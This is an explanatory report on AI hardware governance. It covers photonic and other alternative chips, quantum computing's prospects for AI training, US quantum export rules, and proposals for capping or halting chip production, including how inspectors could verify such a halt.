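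Attention creates a further problem because both sets of numbers being multiplied change with the text, so an interferometer mesh needs new settings each time they change. Calculating the settings for a 12 × 12 mesh takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, according to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). The light crosses the chip in less than a billionth of a second.

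### Studies that find an advantage

*What is next for LLMs?*, a 2025 review, concludes that the most advanced photonic systems beat electronic ones by "orders of magnitude" in efficiency and density. But the review credits an Nvidia GPU with only 0.63 trillion operations per joule, less than a quarter of what an H100 achieves at 8 bits. Figures for photonic prototypes also often leave out converters, lasers or memory.

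Zhu and colleagues make a better case because they also simulated those parts. They modelled eight small cores with 12 colours of light, 8-bit numbers and a 5 GHz clock. One design used less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200 on the arithmetic in an attention layer. It sets both inputs and weights with fast modulators, so it can handle changing weights, and it reuses each converted number many times. Designs based on microrings did much worse in the same test, and interferometer meshes couldn't do the task at all.

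The result shows that converters don't rule out an advantage, but a simulation can't show that a fab could make thousands of these parts accurately enough. Some of the researchers behind the simulation designed the chip that did best in it. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues were less optimistic about the designs they studied. They put the upper limits at 15 trillion operations per second per watt for microrings, 10 trillion for interferometer meshes and 0.4 trillion for grids that dim the light with absorbers. These limits assume only enough accuracy to match 4-bit weights. Nvidia's B300 already does about 12 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, including the power used by its memory.

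Another approach is to convert signals between analogue and digital form less often. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, describes a Microsoft computer that passes signals around a loop of optics and analogue electronics until they settle, and only then converts the answer to digital form. So far it has handled only small models.

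### Moving data with light

Optical links are much closer to wide use than optical processors. A link turns a digital signal into pulses of light and back without doing any arithmetic. The receiver only has to tell a few brightness levels apart, so noise that would spoil an analogue calculation does little harm.

Lightmatter has shifted its focus from processors to linking chips, to which it now describes itself as "fully committed". Moyer's *Lightmatter Connects Chiplets Optically* recounts that, while working on processors, the company found that the connections between them were holding back performance. Its Passage M1000 is a slab of silicon that sits under other chips and carries data between them as light. Evertiq (2025) reports that it connects to 256 optical fibres, and Lightmatter gives its total bandwidth as 114 terabits a second. That is about 14 TB a second, or 16 times what one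 H100 can exchange with other chips, though several chips would share it. A fibre can carry several colours of light at once without mixing them up, and Lightmatter (2025) has shown a laser module that supplies up to 16 per fibre.

These links don't need advanced lithography either. GlobalFoundries makes the M1000 on its Fotonix process, which TechInsights' *GF Fotonix Unites CMOS, Photonics* lists as 45 nm.

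Optical links could help a country with older fabs because slow chips need surprisingly fast connections. Suppose a developer splits each layer of a model across P chips. Each chip calculates part of the result, and then the chips exchange their parts so that all of them have the total. With a common method, each chip sends

data sent per chip = 2 × (P − 1) / P × size of the result

Each chip sends 1.75 times the size of the result when there are 8 chips, and 1.97 times when there are 64. If a developer replaces 8 fast chips with 64 that are each an eighth as fast, total traffic therefore rises ninefold. To finish in the same time, each slow chip needs a connection at least as fast as a fast chip's.

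Copper can carry data at full speed for only a metre or two, but optical fibre can connect many racks at that speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix already relies on optical links, and Chinese companies such as Innolight are among the world's largest makers of optical modules. Better links would therefore make it easier to get around a limit on the performance of a single chip.

### Other ways to compute

In-memory analogue chips do arithmetic inside the memory. Each cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance, the chip applies an input as a voltage, and the current through the cell is the product of the two. The currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. Because the weights stay in place, the chip avoids most of the energy needed to move them. Patel and Singh estimate that fetching 64 bits from external memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for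 a calculation. IBM's Hermes chip, made on a 14 nm process, reaches 9.8 trillion operations per second per watt. In 2025 Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues combined it with a photonic multiplier in an image classifier that was 97.7% accurate, about one point below the digital version. Hermes holds about 4.2 million weights, so a 70-billion-weight model would need almost 17,000 of the chips. In-memory analogue computing is still probably the most promising of these alternatives for AI, since it stores the weights where it uses them.

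Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, which send short pulses only when they have something to pass on, so inactive parts of the chip use little power. In 2025 Intel researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the company's Loihi 2 chip. In preliminary results, the adapted model ran up to three times as fast as a conventional language model on a small GPU and used half the energy. It was almost 200 times smaller than a model with 70 billion weights. Loihi 2 also does not avoid lithography controls, because Intel makes it with a process that uses EUV.

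Reversible chips are designed to recover energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle. An H100 uses about 100 million times that much for one 8-bit operation, so there is plenty of room to improve. A reversible circuit avoids erasing information and moves charge back and forth gradually instead of dumping it. In 2025 the start-up Vaire tested a chip that recovered some of the energy in simple circuits, which is very far from running a language model. Switching more slowly wastes less energy, so an efficient reversible computer might need many more chips to do the same work, which would make it a poor fit for a country short of wafers.

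Superconducting chips use metals such as niobium, which lose all electrical resistance when cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero. Their switches can run at tens of gigahertz on very little energy, although removing each watt of heat takes several hundred watts of refrigeration. The American start-up Snowcap Compute raised $23 million in 2025 and planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026. The largest test circuits have had about a million switches, compared with the H100's 80 billion transistors, and no dense memory works at such low temperatures. The switches are large enough for older fabs to print.

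Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise. Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Silicon* that digital circuits use energy to hold ones and zeros steady against thermal noise, whereas a physical system left to itself settles towards low-energy states. If an engineer arranges for those states to represent good answers, the chip can find them by settling. In October 2025 the start-up Extropic estimated from simulations that its design could generate tiny pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. That narrow task suits random sampling unusually well. Most of the computation in language models is matrix multiplication, so they would probably gain much less.

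### If they worked, would EUV still matter?

A successful photonic processor would make EUV much less important. Zhao and colleagues, who work in Shanghai, kept every feature of their processor at 130 nm or larger. An old DUV machine without immersion can print a half-pitch of about 103 nm, according to the resolution formula with a numerical aperture of 0.75 and a k1 of 0.4. Even a countrywide ban on immersion machines wouldn't stop China from making such parts. The control chips need finer patterns, but SMIC can already make chips at 14 nm and 28 nm. China also has the designers, since Lightelligence's parent, Xizhi Technology, is Chinese.

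The amount of hardware would be a bigger problem. Matching one H100 at 16 bits takes 15 of Lightmatter's processors, which together contain about 21,000 mm² of photonic silicon. A 300 mm wafer fits about three such sets, compared with about 60 H100 dies. China has many older fabs, so it might be able to produce enough wafers, but a million H100-equivalents would also take 15 million of these complicated packages.

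Memory would remain a point of control. Photonic processors still need electronic memory to store model weights, and a faster optical core would need that memory to deliver data faster. Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory could therefore slow even a country that had found a way around EUV. In-memory analogue chips would weaken that control too, if they could hold large models.

Patel and Singh judge that photonic and neuromorphic chips aren't ready for production at the scale of frontier AI, and the measured results support this. For the next few years, these chips give little reason to doubt lithography controls. But a government that expects to deny China EUV until the late 2030s is also betting that more than a decade of research won't produce a good processor that older fabs can make.

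A worldwide limit would be even more vulnerable, because it depends on inspectors having only a few fabs to watch. If chips from production lines as cheap as Q.ANT's could run large models well, inspectors would have to watch older fabs and university cleanrooms in dozens of countries.

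## Quantum computers, and rules for hardware that does not yet matter

If quantum computers could train large AI models, controls on lithography and memory would lose much of their effect, because quantum computers rely on different parts. Nobody has yet found a practical way to train such models on them. The United States has nonetheless restricted exports of quantum computers since 2024, and its rule is a useful example of a limit on immature hardware.

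### Qubits and errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a mixture of the two, with a number called an amplitude for each. Every extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so n qubits have 2ⁿ of them. A model's 70 billion weights would fit in the amplitudes of 37 qubits. But nobody can read the amplitudes directly. Measuring 37 qubits gives just 37 ordinary bits, partly at random, and destroys the mixture. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, so that the measurement probably gives a right one. Researchers know how to do this for only some kinds of problem.

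Qubits are also error-prone. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) puts the error rate of current quantum operations at 0.1% to 1%, and assumes that long calculations need a rate closer to one error in 10¹⁸ operations. To reach that rate, engineers spread each "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly check them for errors. By the formula the paper uses, a logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%, or about 900 at 0.01%. *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations of logical qubits with superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms.

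Error correction makes slow machines slower. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys roughly 10⁵ error-corrected quantum operations, compared with 10¹⁸ ordinary ones on an H100, a gap of about 10¹³. The comparison is crude, since the two kinds of operation do different things and prices for experimental machines may fall. Still, a gap that large cancels out most modest speedups. Grover's algorithm, for example, can search N items in about √N steps. If each step costs 10¹³ times as much, it breaks even when

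10¹³ × √N = N, which gives N = 10²⁶

The largest search for good training settings that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried several hundred settings. Matrix multiplication, the main work in AI, is also done at too small a scale for a quantum computer to help. A quantum computer could multiply two N × N matrices in roughly N² steps instead of N³. By the same arithmetic, it would break even when the matrices were 10¹³ numbers wide, but those in Meta's Llama 3 405B are only about 16,000 wide.

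### A proposed route to faster training

Some quantum algorithms could offer much larger speedups, because their running time grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In 2024 Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed using one of them to train ordinary neural networks. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, November 2026) estimated how long each step would take.

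The first step is to turn training into linear algebra. Each step of ordinary training changes every weight slightly, by an amount that depends on the other weights in a complicated way. Liu's method approximates these changes with products of weights and treats each product as a separate unknown. For two weights a and b, the unknowns are a, b, a², ab, b² and so on. Wolf and colleagues stop at products of three weights and combine 100 training steps into one set of linear equations. For a 70-billion-weight model, these equations would have about 3 × 10³⁴ unknowns, which would fit in the amplitudes of 115 qubits.

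This approximation works only if small errors die out from one training step to the next. In the simplest case, the model's loss (the measure of its mistakes) has to curve upwards in every direction, which Wolf and colleagues call "an unnatural requirement" for typical networks. The method also requires calculating the coefficients of the equations, including the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss. That calculation takes time proportional to the number of weights, as ordinary training does.

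Next, the quantum computer has to load the starting weights and the equations. If only r of the model's d weights are non-zero, loading them takes roughly r × log d steps. A model with 70 billion non-zero weights can't use this shortcut, and loading them one at a time would cancel the speedup.

The third step is to solve the equations with the HHL algorithm, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd. Its running time grows as

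time ∝ log N × s² × κ² / ε

where N is the number of unknowns, s is the number of unknowns in each equation, κ measures how sensitive the solution is to small errors, and ε is the error allowed in the answer. The logarithm keeps the first term small even for enormous models. The other terms can still be large. With 100 training steps, κ is about 200, so κ² alone multiplies the time by 40,000. If every weight affects every other, s is so large that the speedup disappears.

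Finally, someone has to read out the trained weights, which exist only as amplitudes. Each measurement destroys the solution, so the computer has to load and solve the equations again for the next one. Reading r weights takes about

runs = r × ln r + r³ / ε²

For 100 weights and an error of 1%, that is 10 billion runs.

### When would the quantum computer win?

Wolf and colleagues compared quantum and ordinary computers three times, including more of the process each time. For a result with 100 non-zero weights, the quantum computer would catch up at these sizes:

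| What they compared | Weights in the model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations once | About 10³ | About 10⁹ seconds (32 years) |
| Solving, with loading and readout | About 10⁶ | About 10¹⁹ seconds (320 billion years) |
| The whole process, against ordinary training | Over 10²⁰ | Over 10¹⁹ seconds (320 billion years) |

The last row describes a model more than a billion times larger than one with 70 billion weights, and a training time more than 20 times the age of the universe.

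Those times depend heavily on the assumptions. Wolf and colleagues based the computation needed for ordinary training on the image classifier ResNet. They assumed that a quantum operation takes 10 nanoseconds, which is optimistic, and that an ordinary processor does 10⁹ operations a second, about a millionth of what an H100 can do. With an H100, the model would have to be about a million times larger before ordinary training took as long as quantum training. The quantum computer would still need more than 10¹⁹ seconds, because its time barely depends on the size of the model.

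A million quantum computers sharing the 10 billion runs could cut the time from 320 billion years to 320,000. Wolf and colleagues used an older method of solving the equations because it was the only one with a published resource estimate of the kind they needed. Newer solvers should need far fewer operations. The figure of 10¹⁹ seconds is therefore a poor guide to what quantum computers could ever do.

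Calculating the gradient is a firmer obstacle. The quantum method needs one ordinary gradient calculation for every 100 training steps, while ordinary training needs 100, so training would be at most about 100 times faster even if the quantum part took no time. That would still be very valuable, but the quantum computer would return only 100 weights, whereas ordinary training returns all of them. When Wolf and colleagues assumed that 10% of the weights were non-zero, the quantum computer never caught up once they included readout. It keeps its advantage in solving the equations only if the number of non-zero weights grows more slowly than the fifth root of the model's size, which is about 150 for a model with 70 billion weights.

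### Three obstacles for other methods

Many other quantum algorithms for AI need a fast way to load ordinary data. Their designers usually assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let the computer look up many items at once in superposition. The best-known design activates only a few components for each lookup, but the total number of components it needs is proportional to the number of items, which could mean 10¹³ components for a language model's training data. Correcting errors in all of them would remove the speed advantage. Gundlach and colleagues think that with a good QRAM, quantum computers could be useful for clustering huge datasets, which developers do to remove duplicates and choose training data.

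Ordinary computers can also catch up through better algorithms. In the best-known case, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash designed a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one. It needed the data stored in a special structure. Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer with a similar structure could sample the larger entries more often, and that a small sample was enough to make recommendations. Her algorithm removed the exponential advantage. Researchers have since done the same for some quantum methods of classification, clustering and regression.

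*Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (Kerenidis, 2026) points out that a smaller quantum advantage remains, and that algorithms like Tang's seem slower in practice than the ordinary methods people already use. Kerenidis may be right that quantum computers could still beat those methods, but the smaller advantage has to make up for the 10¹³ gap in cost.

Quantum neural networks avoid loading a whole dataset at once. They are quantum circuits with adjustable settings, which an ordinary computer improves using measurements of the output. In many of these circuits, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, so the measurements don't show which way to change the settings. This problem is called a barren plateau. If the gradient's variance halves with each extra qubit, detecting the gradient in a 50-qubit circuit takes around 10¹⁵ measurements. Engineers can design circuits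 without barren plateaus, but ordinary computers can often simulate those circuits efficiently.

Kerenidis proposes a circuit that avoids barren plateaus and is still hard to simulate. At the size he recommends, simulating one answer takes about 10¹⁵ ordinary operations. An H100 can do that many 16-bit operations in about a second, although a simulation might need more precise numbers. Simulating a somewhat larger version would take one of the world's fastest supercomputers more than a second per answer. Training would also be slow, because with 250 qubits each step would need 100,000 different circuits, each run many times. Kerenidis leaves open whether the circuit would be good at any useful task.

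Tests suggest that small quantum models rarely help with ordinary data. Pere (2025), in *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?*, tried them on 27 datasets and found that they did no better than chance in 81.5% of cases. One type of quantum model beat logistic regression, a very simple ordinary method, in 17% of cases, but beat the best of six ordinary methods in only 1%. Pere also built a dataset with a hidden quantum pattern. A measurement designed for that pattern had a large advantage, but general-purpose quantum models stayed close to chance. These tests can't rule out an advantage for larger quantum models.

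### The strongest evidence for quantum AI

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, found a way around the loading problem. They proved that a small quantum computer can classify data with exponentially less memory than any ordinary computer processing the same data stream. The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

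Their method uses each piece of data once and then discards it. Suppose the data is a table of N entries, each either 0 or 1, and the computer sees M entries picked at random:

1. When it sees a 1, the computer rotates the part of the quantum state that stands for that entry by a tiny angle, π × N / M. When it sees a 0, it does nothing.
2. Each entry comes up about M / N times, so the rotations for a 1 add up to about π, which flips the sign of that entry's amplitude.
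3. The signs now record the whole table, although the computer never stored it. A quantum algorithm can use them as if it had looked up every entry at once.

An algorithm that consults the table Q times needs about N × Q² / ε entries in total, so the method suits algorithms that rarely consult the table. To read out the result, Zhao and colleagues take measurements that produce a small ordinary model, which can classify new examples without the quantum computer.

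They also simulated the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, it matched the accuracy of ordinary algorithms that needed 10,000 to a million times as much memory. At 4,000 physical qubits each, 60 logical qubits would take 240,000 physical ones. A million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, or about 240 MB, which is less than a thousandth of the memory in one B300, so the advantage would matter only for far larger datasets.

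The method saves memory, but it may not save time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory to hold the data would take a comparable time and might be faster in practice. They also studied simpler tasks than training a language model. A country short of high-bandwidth memory couldn't use the method to replace it, because n qubits can't reliably store more than n ordinary bits, and a language model has to keep billions of weights available.

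Gundlach and colleagues conclude that quantum computers need a breakthrough to have much effect on deep learning in the next decade or two. They accept that progress could speed up once researchers have large error-corrected machines to experiment on. Zhao and colleagues' result is a good reason to take that possibility seriously because it removed an obstacle that many people thought was fundamental.

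### The US controls on quantum computers

The September 2024 rule that restricted know-how for gate-all-around transistors also introduced controls on quantum computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security based them on the number of working physical qubits and the error rate of an operation on two qubits:

| Physical qubits | The rule applies if the error rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
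| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The limits are looser for small machines because a large one can correct more errors. Combining qubit count and error rate also keeps a company from escaping the rule by building many poor qubits or a few excellent ones. But the steps between limits leave gaps, so a machine with 99 qubits and an error rate of 0.05% is exempt, while one with 100 qubits and the same error rate is not.

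The rule also covers parts and materials. Superconducting qubits typically work at 0.02 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero) or colder, so the bureau restricted refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts (millionths of a watt) of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. It also restricted control chips that work at 4.5 kelvin or below, very low-noise amplifiers, equipment for testing cold wafers, and purified forms of silicon and germanium used to make another kind of qubit.

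The licensing policy is the same as for the transistor know-how, but exporters don't need a licence if the destination has equivalent controls and qualifies for an exemption. The exemption gives allies a reason to adopt the same rules, whereas the MATCH Act relies on the threat of American controls on their companies.

The bureau was much more lenient about foreign researchers. Sharing restricted technology with a foreign researcher inside the United States can count as an export, but a general licence lets companies and universities share quantum technology with Chinese researchers, including new recruits, if they file annual reports. More than half of US degrees in quantum fields go to temporary residents, and the bureau thought requiring individual licences would be "devastating" to progress.

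The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), gives national security as the purpose. The rule mentions AI as a reason to control gate-all-around transistors, but it justifies the qubit thresholds by how technologically advanced the quantum computers that meet them are. Codebreaking is a more obvious worry than AI, because a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use.

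### How to write a limit on immature hardware

A government that wanted to stop new hardware from undermining its AI controls would have to decide what to measure before anyone knew which design would succeed. It could draw several options from the quantum rule and the existing chip rules.

#### Naming the device

The simplest rule names a type of device. The United States once had a separate export control on "neural network integrated circuits". The September 2024 rule removed it because a newer performance-based control on AI chips had made it unnecessary.

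A rule on "photonic processors" would be hard to word. In Lightmatter's processor, light carries the inputs but electronic circuits apply the weights, so a narrow definition might miss it. A broad definition might include the company's optical links, which do no arithmetic. Quantum computers are easier to define, but the bureau still had to explain that photonic ones count even though they create their qubits only while running. It also excluded quantum annealers, which solve problems by settling into a low-energy state.

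#### Counting operations

Existing chip rules use total processing performance (TPP), which depends on operations per second. Lightmatter's processor has a TPP of about 1,050, below the lowest US threshold of 1,600, yet 15 of them match an H100. An analogue chip's TPP also depends on how many bits of precision the seller says it has, so Lightmatter's would fall to about 260 if the company called it a 4-bit device. A quantum computer would have a TPP near zero even if it were extremely useful, because its advantage comes from needing fewer operations.

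A limit on operations per joule would be worse. Set at 5 trillion, it would ban IBM's experimental Hermes chip, which holds only about 4 million weights, but allow the H100. A quantum computer would again score close to zero, especially if the measure included the power its refrigerator uses.

#### Controlling a component

A component control works best if every competing design needs the part and few other products do. The large refrigerators used in some quantum computers have relatively few other uses, but trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines don't need that kind. Photonic chips use lasers, modulators and converters that telecommunications companies also need, and China already has a large industry making optical modules. High-bandwidth memory is a better target because a photonic chip running a large model would probably still need it, though restricting it wouldn't stop a quantum computer.

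#### Restricting research

A ban on research could take effect earliest, before anyone had a product to export. It would also do the most damage if the technology turned out to pose no AI risk, because limits on photonics research would hold back communications and limits on quantum research would hold back chemistry and work on error correction. Researchers in many countries already publish in both fields, so one country acting alone would mostly send its scientists elsewhere. The US government was worried enough about losing scientists that it let Chinese researchers keep working on quantum technology.

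#### Setting a task

A government could instead base the limit on what the hardware can do. For example, a rule could apply to any system that runs a standard 70-billion-weight model above a certain speed, or trains a smaller one within a certain time and budget. Lightmatter's processor has run language models only up to the size of BERT, and quantum computers can't run large language models, so neither would be affected today. Either would come under the rule if it reached one of those thresholds, whatever parts it used.

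Such a rule would need regular updates as models changed, and a seller might tune a product to fail the test. Inspectors would have to try several models and test groups of devices working together. But this approach seems better than the others for hardware whose final design nobody knows. Until some hardware approaches the limit, governments could ask companies to report their test results each year, much as the quantum rule requires reports on foreign researchers.

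Annual reports would probably give enough warning about photonic chips, because factories take years to go from prototype to mass production. Quantum computers could become important more suddenly, because a new algorithm might make existing machines useful for AI, and researchers could publish it before any government had time to respond.

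## Proposals to cap or halt chip production worldwide

No government has tried to limit how many AI chips the world makes. Researchers and campaigners have discussed the idea since about 2012, with proposals ranging from an annual cap on output to closing the most advanced fabs.

### Gwern's argument

The pseudonymous writer Gwern set out an early version of such a proposal in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written mostly around 2012. Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Gwern asked whether governments could delay whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which some people considered dangerous. Emulation would take enormous computing power, while AI written from scratch might take much less.

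His argument has four steps:

1. Some kinds of AI depend on cheap computing power, so slower progress in hardware would delay them.
2. A few very expensive fabs make the world's advanced chips. Twenty manufacturers could make 130 nm chips, but only five could make 22 nm ones.
3. Fabs are fragile, and they are hard to hide or replace.
4. Governments that controlled the fabs could therefore slow hardware progress.

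A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and more than $9 billion in 2012. Gwern expected this rising cost to keep production concentrated even under heavy regulation. If companies switched to many small fabs, their chips would cost so much more that progress would slow anyway.

His evidence of fragility comes from accidents. In 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab dipped for 0.07 seconds, which cut that quarter's world output of flash memory by about 7.5%. In 2011 floods in Thailand hit a region with a quarter of the world's hard-drive capacity, and the storage company Backblaze's costs took two years to return to pre-flood levels. These cases show that supply can fall quickly, but they are weaker evidence for a lasting slowdown. Toshiba's fab was back at full output within two days, and hard-drive makers were merging at the time of the floods, which probably also kept prices up.

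Gwern thought only governments could carry out such a plan, and dismissed terrorism as ineffective and foolish. He was encouraged by the history of nuclear weapons, which spread to far fewer countries than experts had feared. But he didn't argue that governments should slow Moore's law, and he warned that slower economic growth would cause deaths.

### From PauseAI to a moratorium

The campaign group PauseAI wants an international ban on creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *Implementing a Pause internationally* proposes enforcing the ban through hardware. Governments would start with export controls and tracking of chip sales, then tighten the rules as training became cheaper. Eventually they would stop hardware from becoming more capable. This last step would not limit how many chips fabs made, so developers could still join more of them together.

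In 2026 some campaigners called for a complete halt to making and selling accelerators for data centres. They argue that freely downloadable models trail the best private ones by a few months to a year and a half, so safety rules for the leading companies can't protect anyone for longer than that. They also think a fab is much harder to hide than a data centre. Under this plan existing chips would keep working. Other campaigners would permanently close the most advanced fabs and pay owners to hand over their existing chips.

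*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* outlined a "Chip Production Moratorium" in 2025. Rival governments would only have to check that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips, without monitoring what each other's computers were doing. The paper suggests that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on existing chips or on research. This claim is hard to reconcile with a draft treaty that the same three researchers helped write a few months later. The treaty would ban some AI research because better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year.

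### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of 15 articles, with notes on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

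#### Where existing chips would go

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s could usually stay where they are and add monitoring. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100s would move their chips to larger sites and use them remotely. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

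Governments would look for the largest clusters first:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding it | Useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, police stings |
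| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Payments to owners, police stings |

The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need to break the training limit, but they conflict with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 chips. The slower timetable looks more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

#### What would happen to new chips

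Article VI, on chip production, would put monitors at every stage from fabrication onwards, covering processor dies, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and server assembly. Scher and colleagues also suggest monitoring key inputs such as EUV machines. Monitors would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

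The Executive Council could, but would not have to, set an annual cap on chip output that allowed companies to replace old chips and expand a little. The cap would stop a country from building up so many chips that it could leave the treaty and quickly train a dangerous model.

Members could normally sell chips to each other. The whole Council would have to agree to sales of machines for making AI chips, because a fab can keep producing chips for many years after a country leaves the treaty. Non-members would normally get neither. They would also need permission to buy other chips made at 28 nm or better, including the processors in phones and laptops. Members would have to restrict research into better AI chips and better ways to make them.

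#### Why the draft doesn't ban production

Scher and colleagues considered banning new AI chips and acknowledged that a ban would leave fewer chips to smuggle. If governments also destroyed existing chips, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose to track chips instead because chips that run existing models are useful, and because being allowed to keep them gives countries a reason to join. A ban would still require inspectors to check that fabs making phone chips weren't also making accelerators.

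This choice depends on whether inspectors can tell what chips are doing. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on detecting training. By late 2026, models were helping researchers build their successors, so inspectors would now have to check what finished models were working on. That is much harder, which makes the case for a cap or a ban stronger than it was in 2025.

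### Checking what a fab makes

A halt is easiest to verify if a fab closes completely. *Technical Requirements* rates the technology for confirming a shutdown and for spotting new fabs under construction as ready now. The technology for checking that a working fab makes only permitted chips would need significant further work. A halt that applied only to AI chips would call for such checks, because most advanced fabs would keep running.

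A register of chipmaking tools would show where each lithography machine was, and the machine's logs could show how many wafers it had exposed. EUV machines are easy to count because ASML sells only about 50 a year. But a register couldn't show whether a machine had printed phone chips or accelerators, and it would miss any machine that China built but didn't declare.

Inspectors inside the fab could examine the photomasks and finished dies. AI chips are fairly easy to recognise from their matrix units and, once packaged, their large memory. But inspectors would see only what the fab was making on the day they visited. Scher and colleagues cite a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, which let inspectors monitor former missile plants for 13 years and weigh or X-ray the larger vehicles that left. Chips are much easier than missiles to get past a gate. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, which at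 the yields assumed earlier contain 900 working B300 dies, enough for 450 accelerators. Inspectors would therefore have to track wafers inside the building too.

A large fab draws tens of megawatts, so electricity use would reveal if a supposedly closed one had restarted, but not if a working one had switched from phone chips to accelerators. If TSMC had secretly switched 2% of its wafers in the B300's process family to accelerators at the end of 2025, its power use would hardly have changed, but those wafers would have provided enough dies for about 69,000 B300s a month.

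Satellite images can reveal a new fab years before it opens because the construction sites are so large. Intel built its Fab 42 with a crane that arrived in about 250 truckloads. The images would not show new machines inside an existing building, and probably would not show a production line as small as the one Q.ANT uses for photonic chips.

Counting memory stacks is probably the best check on secret accelerators. A B300 needs eight stacks, so if memory makers shipped 8 million stacks for B300s and only 900,000 B300s reached declared data centres, someone would have to explain the missing 800,000 stacks. A memory maker could still cheat by exaggerating its failures. If it started 10 million stacks and reported that 65% worked when 70% did, it could hide 500,000 stacks, enough for 62,500 B300s. Inspectors could prevent this by asking to see the failed stacks.

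Counting high-bandwidth memory would also miss accelerators that don't use it, which probably include half of Huawei's 2026 output. Counting packaged units would cover those, provided inspectors could get into every packaging plant.

A company that wanted to cheat at every stage would usually need help from its suppliers. TSMC would find that difficult because its memory comes from other companies, mostly in other countries. It would be easier in China, where the government could tell the chipmaker, the memory maker and the packaging company to submit matching false records.

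### Breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would base the limits on breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a cheater would need to reach a dangerous capability. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium stocks and enrichment centrifuges so that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb, which would give other governments time to respond.

For AI, the target would be an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the real time would probably be at least one year even if the estimate was badly wrong. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or only weaker models. Governments would tighten these limits if someone published a more efficient training method.

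If chips were the only constraint, the calculation would be

breakout time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Suppose a dangerous model took 5 × 10²⁷ operations to train, ten times as many as Grok 4. At 40% of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would need a year, so keeping the breakout time to at least two years would mean limiting a potential cheater to 100,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, and that many chips could finish the training in under four months. Halting production would therefore not achieve a two-year breakout time unless inspectors also controlled the existing chips.

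Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each item on a shared list of nuclear-related exports has 6 to 59, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

AI is harder to control in other ways. Iran had no bomb when it signed the deal, whereas the world already has millions of accelerators. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, but nobody can measure how close a model is to being dangerous. AI models also help to build better ones, so a cheater's progress would probably speed up.

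The proposal suggests deleting some of the strongest models, including GPT-6, to gain time. *The Closing Window* points out that governments couldn't prove to each other that they had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

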